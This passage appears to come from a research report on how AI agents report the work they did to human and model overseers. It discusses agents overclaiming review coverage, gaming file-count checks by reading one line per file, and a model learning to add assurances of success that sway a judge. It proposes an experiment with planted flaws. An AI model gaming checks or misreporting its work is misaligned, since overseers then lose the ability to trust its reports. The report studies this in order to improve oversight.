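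*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) offers modest support for listing requirements. The researchers showed 12 people three kinds of summary of an agent's work. People found errors most often with a summary built around the task's specification, and least often with a flowchart of the agent's steps. When people wrongly accepted an answer in these studies, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

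For open-ended work, the report could also list choices that affect the conclusion. For example, an agent that drops incomplete records from a data set may change which people the results describe. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find such choices in code and logs. The researchers wrote a program that groups related evidence using fixed rules rather than a model. In most settings, it helped the reviewing models identify the choices and locate the evidence for them. A report could use a similar program instead of relying on the agent to mention its own important choices.

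If a report only counts files, an agent can easily avoid explaining omissions by opening each file and reading one line. In OverclaimBench, which didn't require explanations, agents accessed every file in 32.1% of runs but read every distinctive line in only 19.3%. The software could print the share of lines read beside each file name. An agent could still load a whole file and pay little attention to it, so it remains useful to plant flaws and check whether the agent finds them.

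If another model reads the reports, confident wording may sway it. Yang and colleagues describe a model, trained to imitate the output of tools, that learned to add assurances of success. These raised its scores from a judging model but not its accuracy. In another test they cite, however, fixed persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

Jeffries found a partial remedy using 46 false answers that agents had actually written. Two models checked each answer under four conditions:

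| What the checker had to judge | Accepted with the tool's text alone | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was supported | 96% | 61% |
| Whether the answer was correct | 98% | 0% |

Neither the better question nor the added facts were enough alone, so a model that reads agents' reports should receive the software's list of unread files and be told to judge whether the report is correct, not just whether the agent's account supports it. The test covered a small set of selected answers, so finding no mistakes does not mean that checkers set up this way never make them.

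### An experiment to compare forms of report

Nobody knows whether specific explanations help readers find more flaws than a bare list of unread files. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers different reports on the same work. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for scoring reports, which keeps the records fixed and varies whether the report is overstated, accurate or overcautious.

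The researchers would first collect about 20 reviews in which an agent left files unread. Each folder would contain two planted flaws that the agent had not reported, one in an unread file and one in a file it had read. The second flaw matters because a good explanation of the unread files might draw reviewers' attention away from the files the agent read. Smyth and colleagues' procedure would help check the flaws. A model should report a flaw when it sees only the relevant files, and stop reporting it after the researchers remove it. The program's ordinary tests should also still pass, as Sun and colleagues required for the changes they planted, so that reviewers can't find the flaws just by running the tests.

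Each review would have four versions of the report, all describing the same flaws that the agent had found:

- a silent report;
- a formulaic report;
- a report with the software's list of unread files and no reasons;
- a report with the same list and a specific explanation for each important omission.

Professional developers would each see four different reviews, one with each form of report, in random order. They would have 15 minutes per review and access to the files and the log. The main measure would be the share of planted flaws they found, calculated separately for read and unread files. The researchers should also record false alarms, confidence and time, since the new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people faster but not meaningfully more accurate.

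In a quarter of the reviews, the specific explanation should be plausible but false, such as "unmodified third-party code" for a library the company had modified. This would show whether false but detailed reasons do more harm than a bare list.

The most important comparison is between the list alone and the list with explanations. If developers found the planted flaw in the unread file 50% of the time with the list and 70% with explanations, researchers would need about 90 reviews of each form to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 385 reviews of each form. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people in each of their studies, too few to detect either difference reliably. If explanations made no difference in a study large enough to detect these differences, users could drop them and spend the time opening the unread files.
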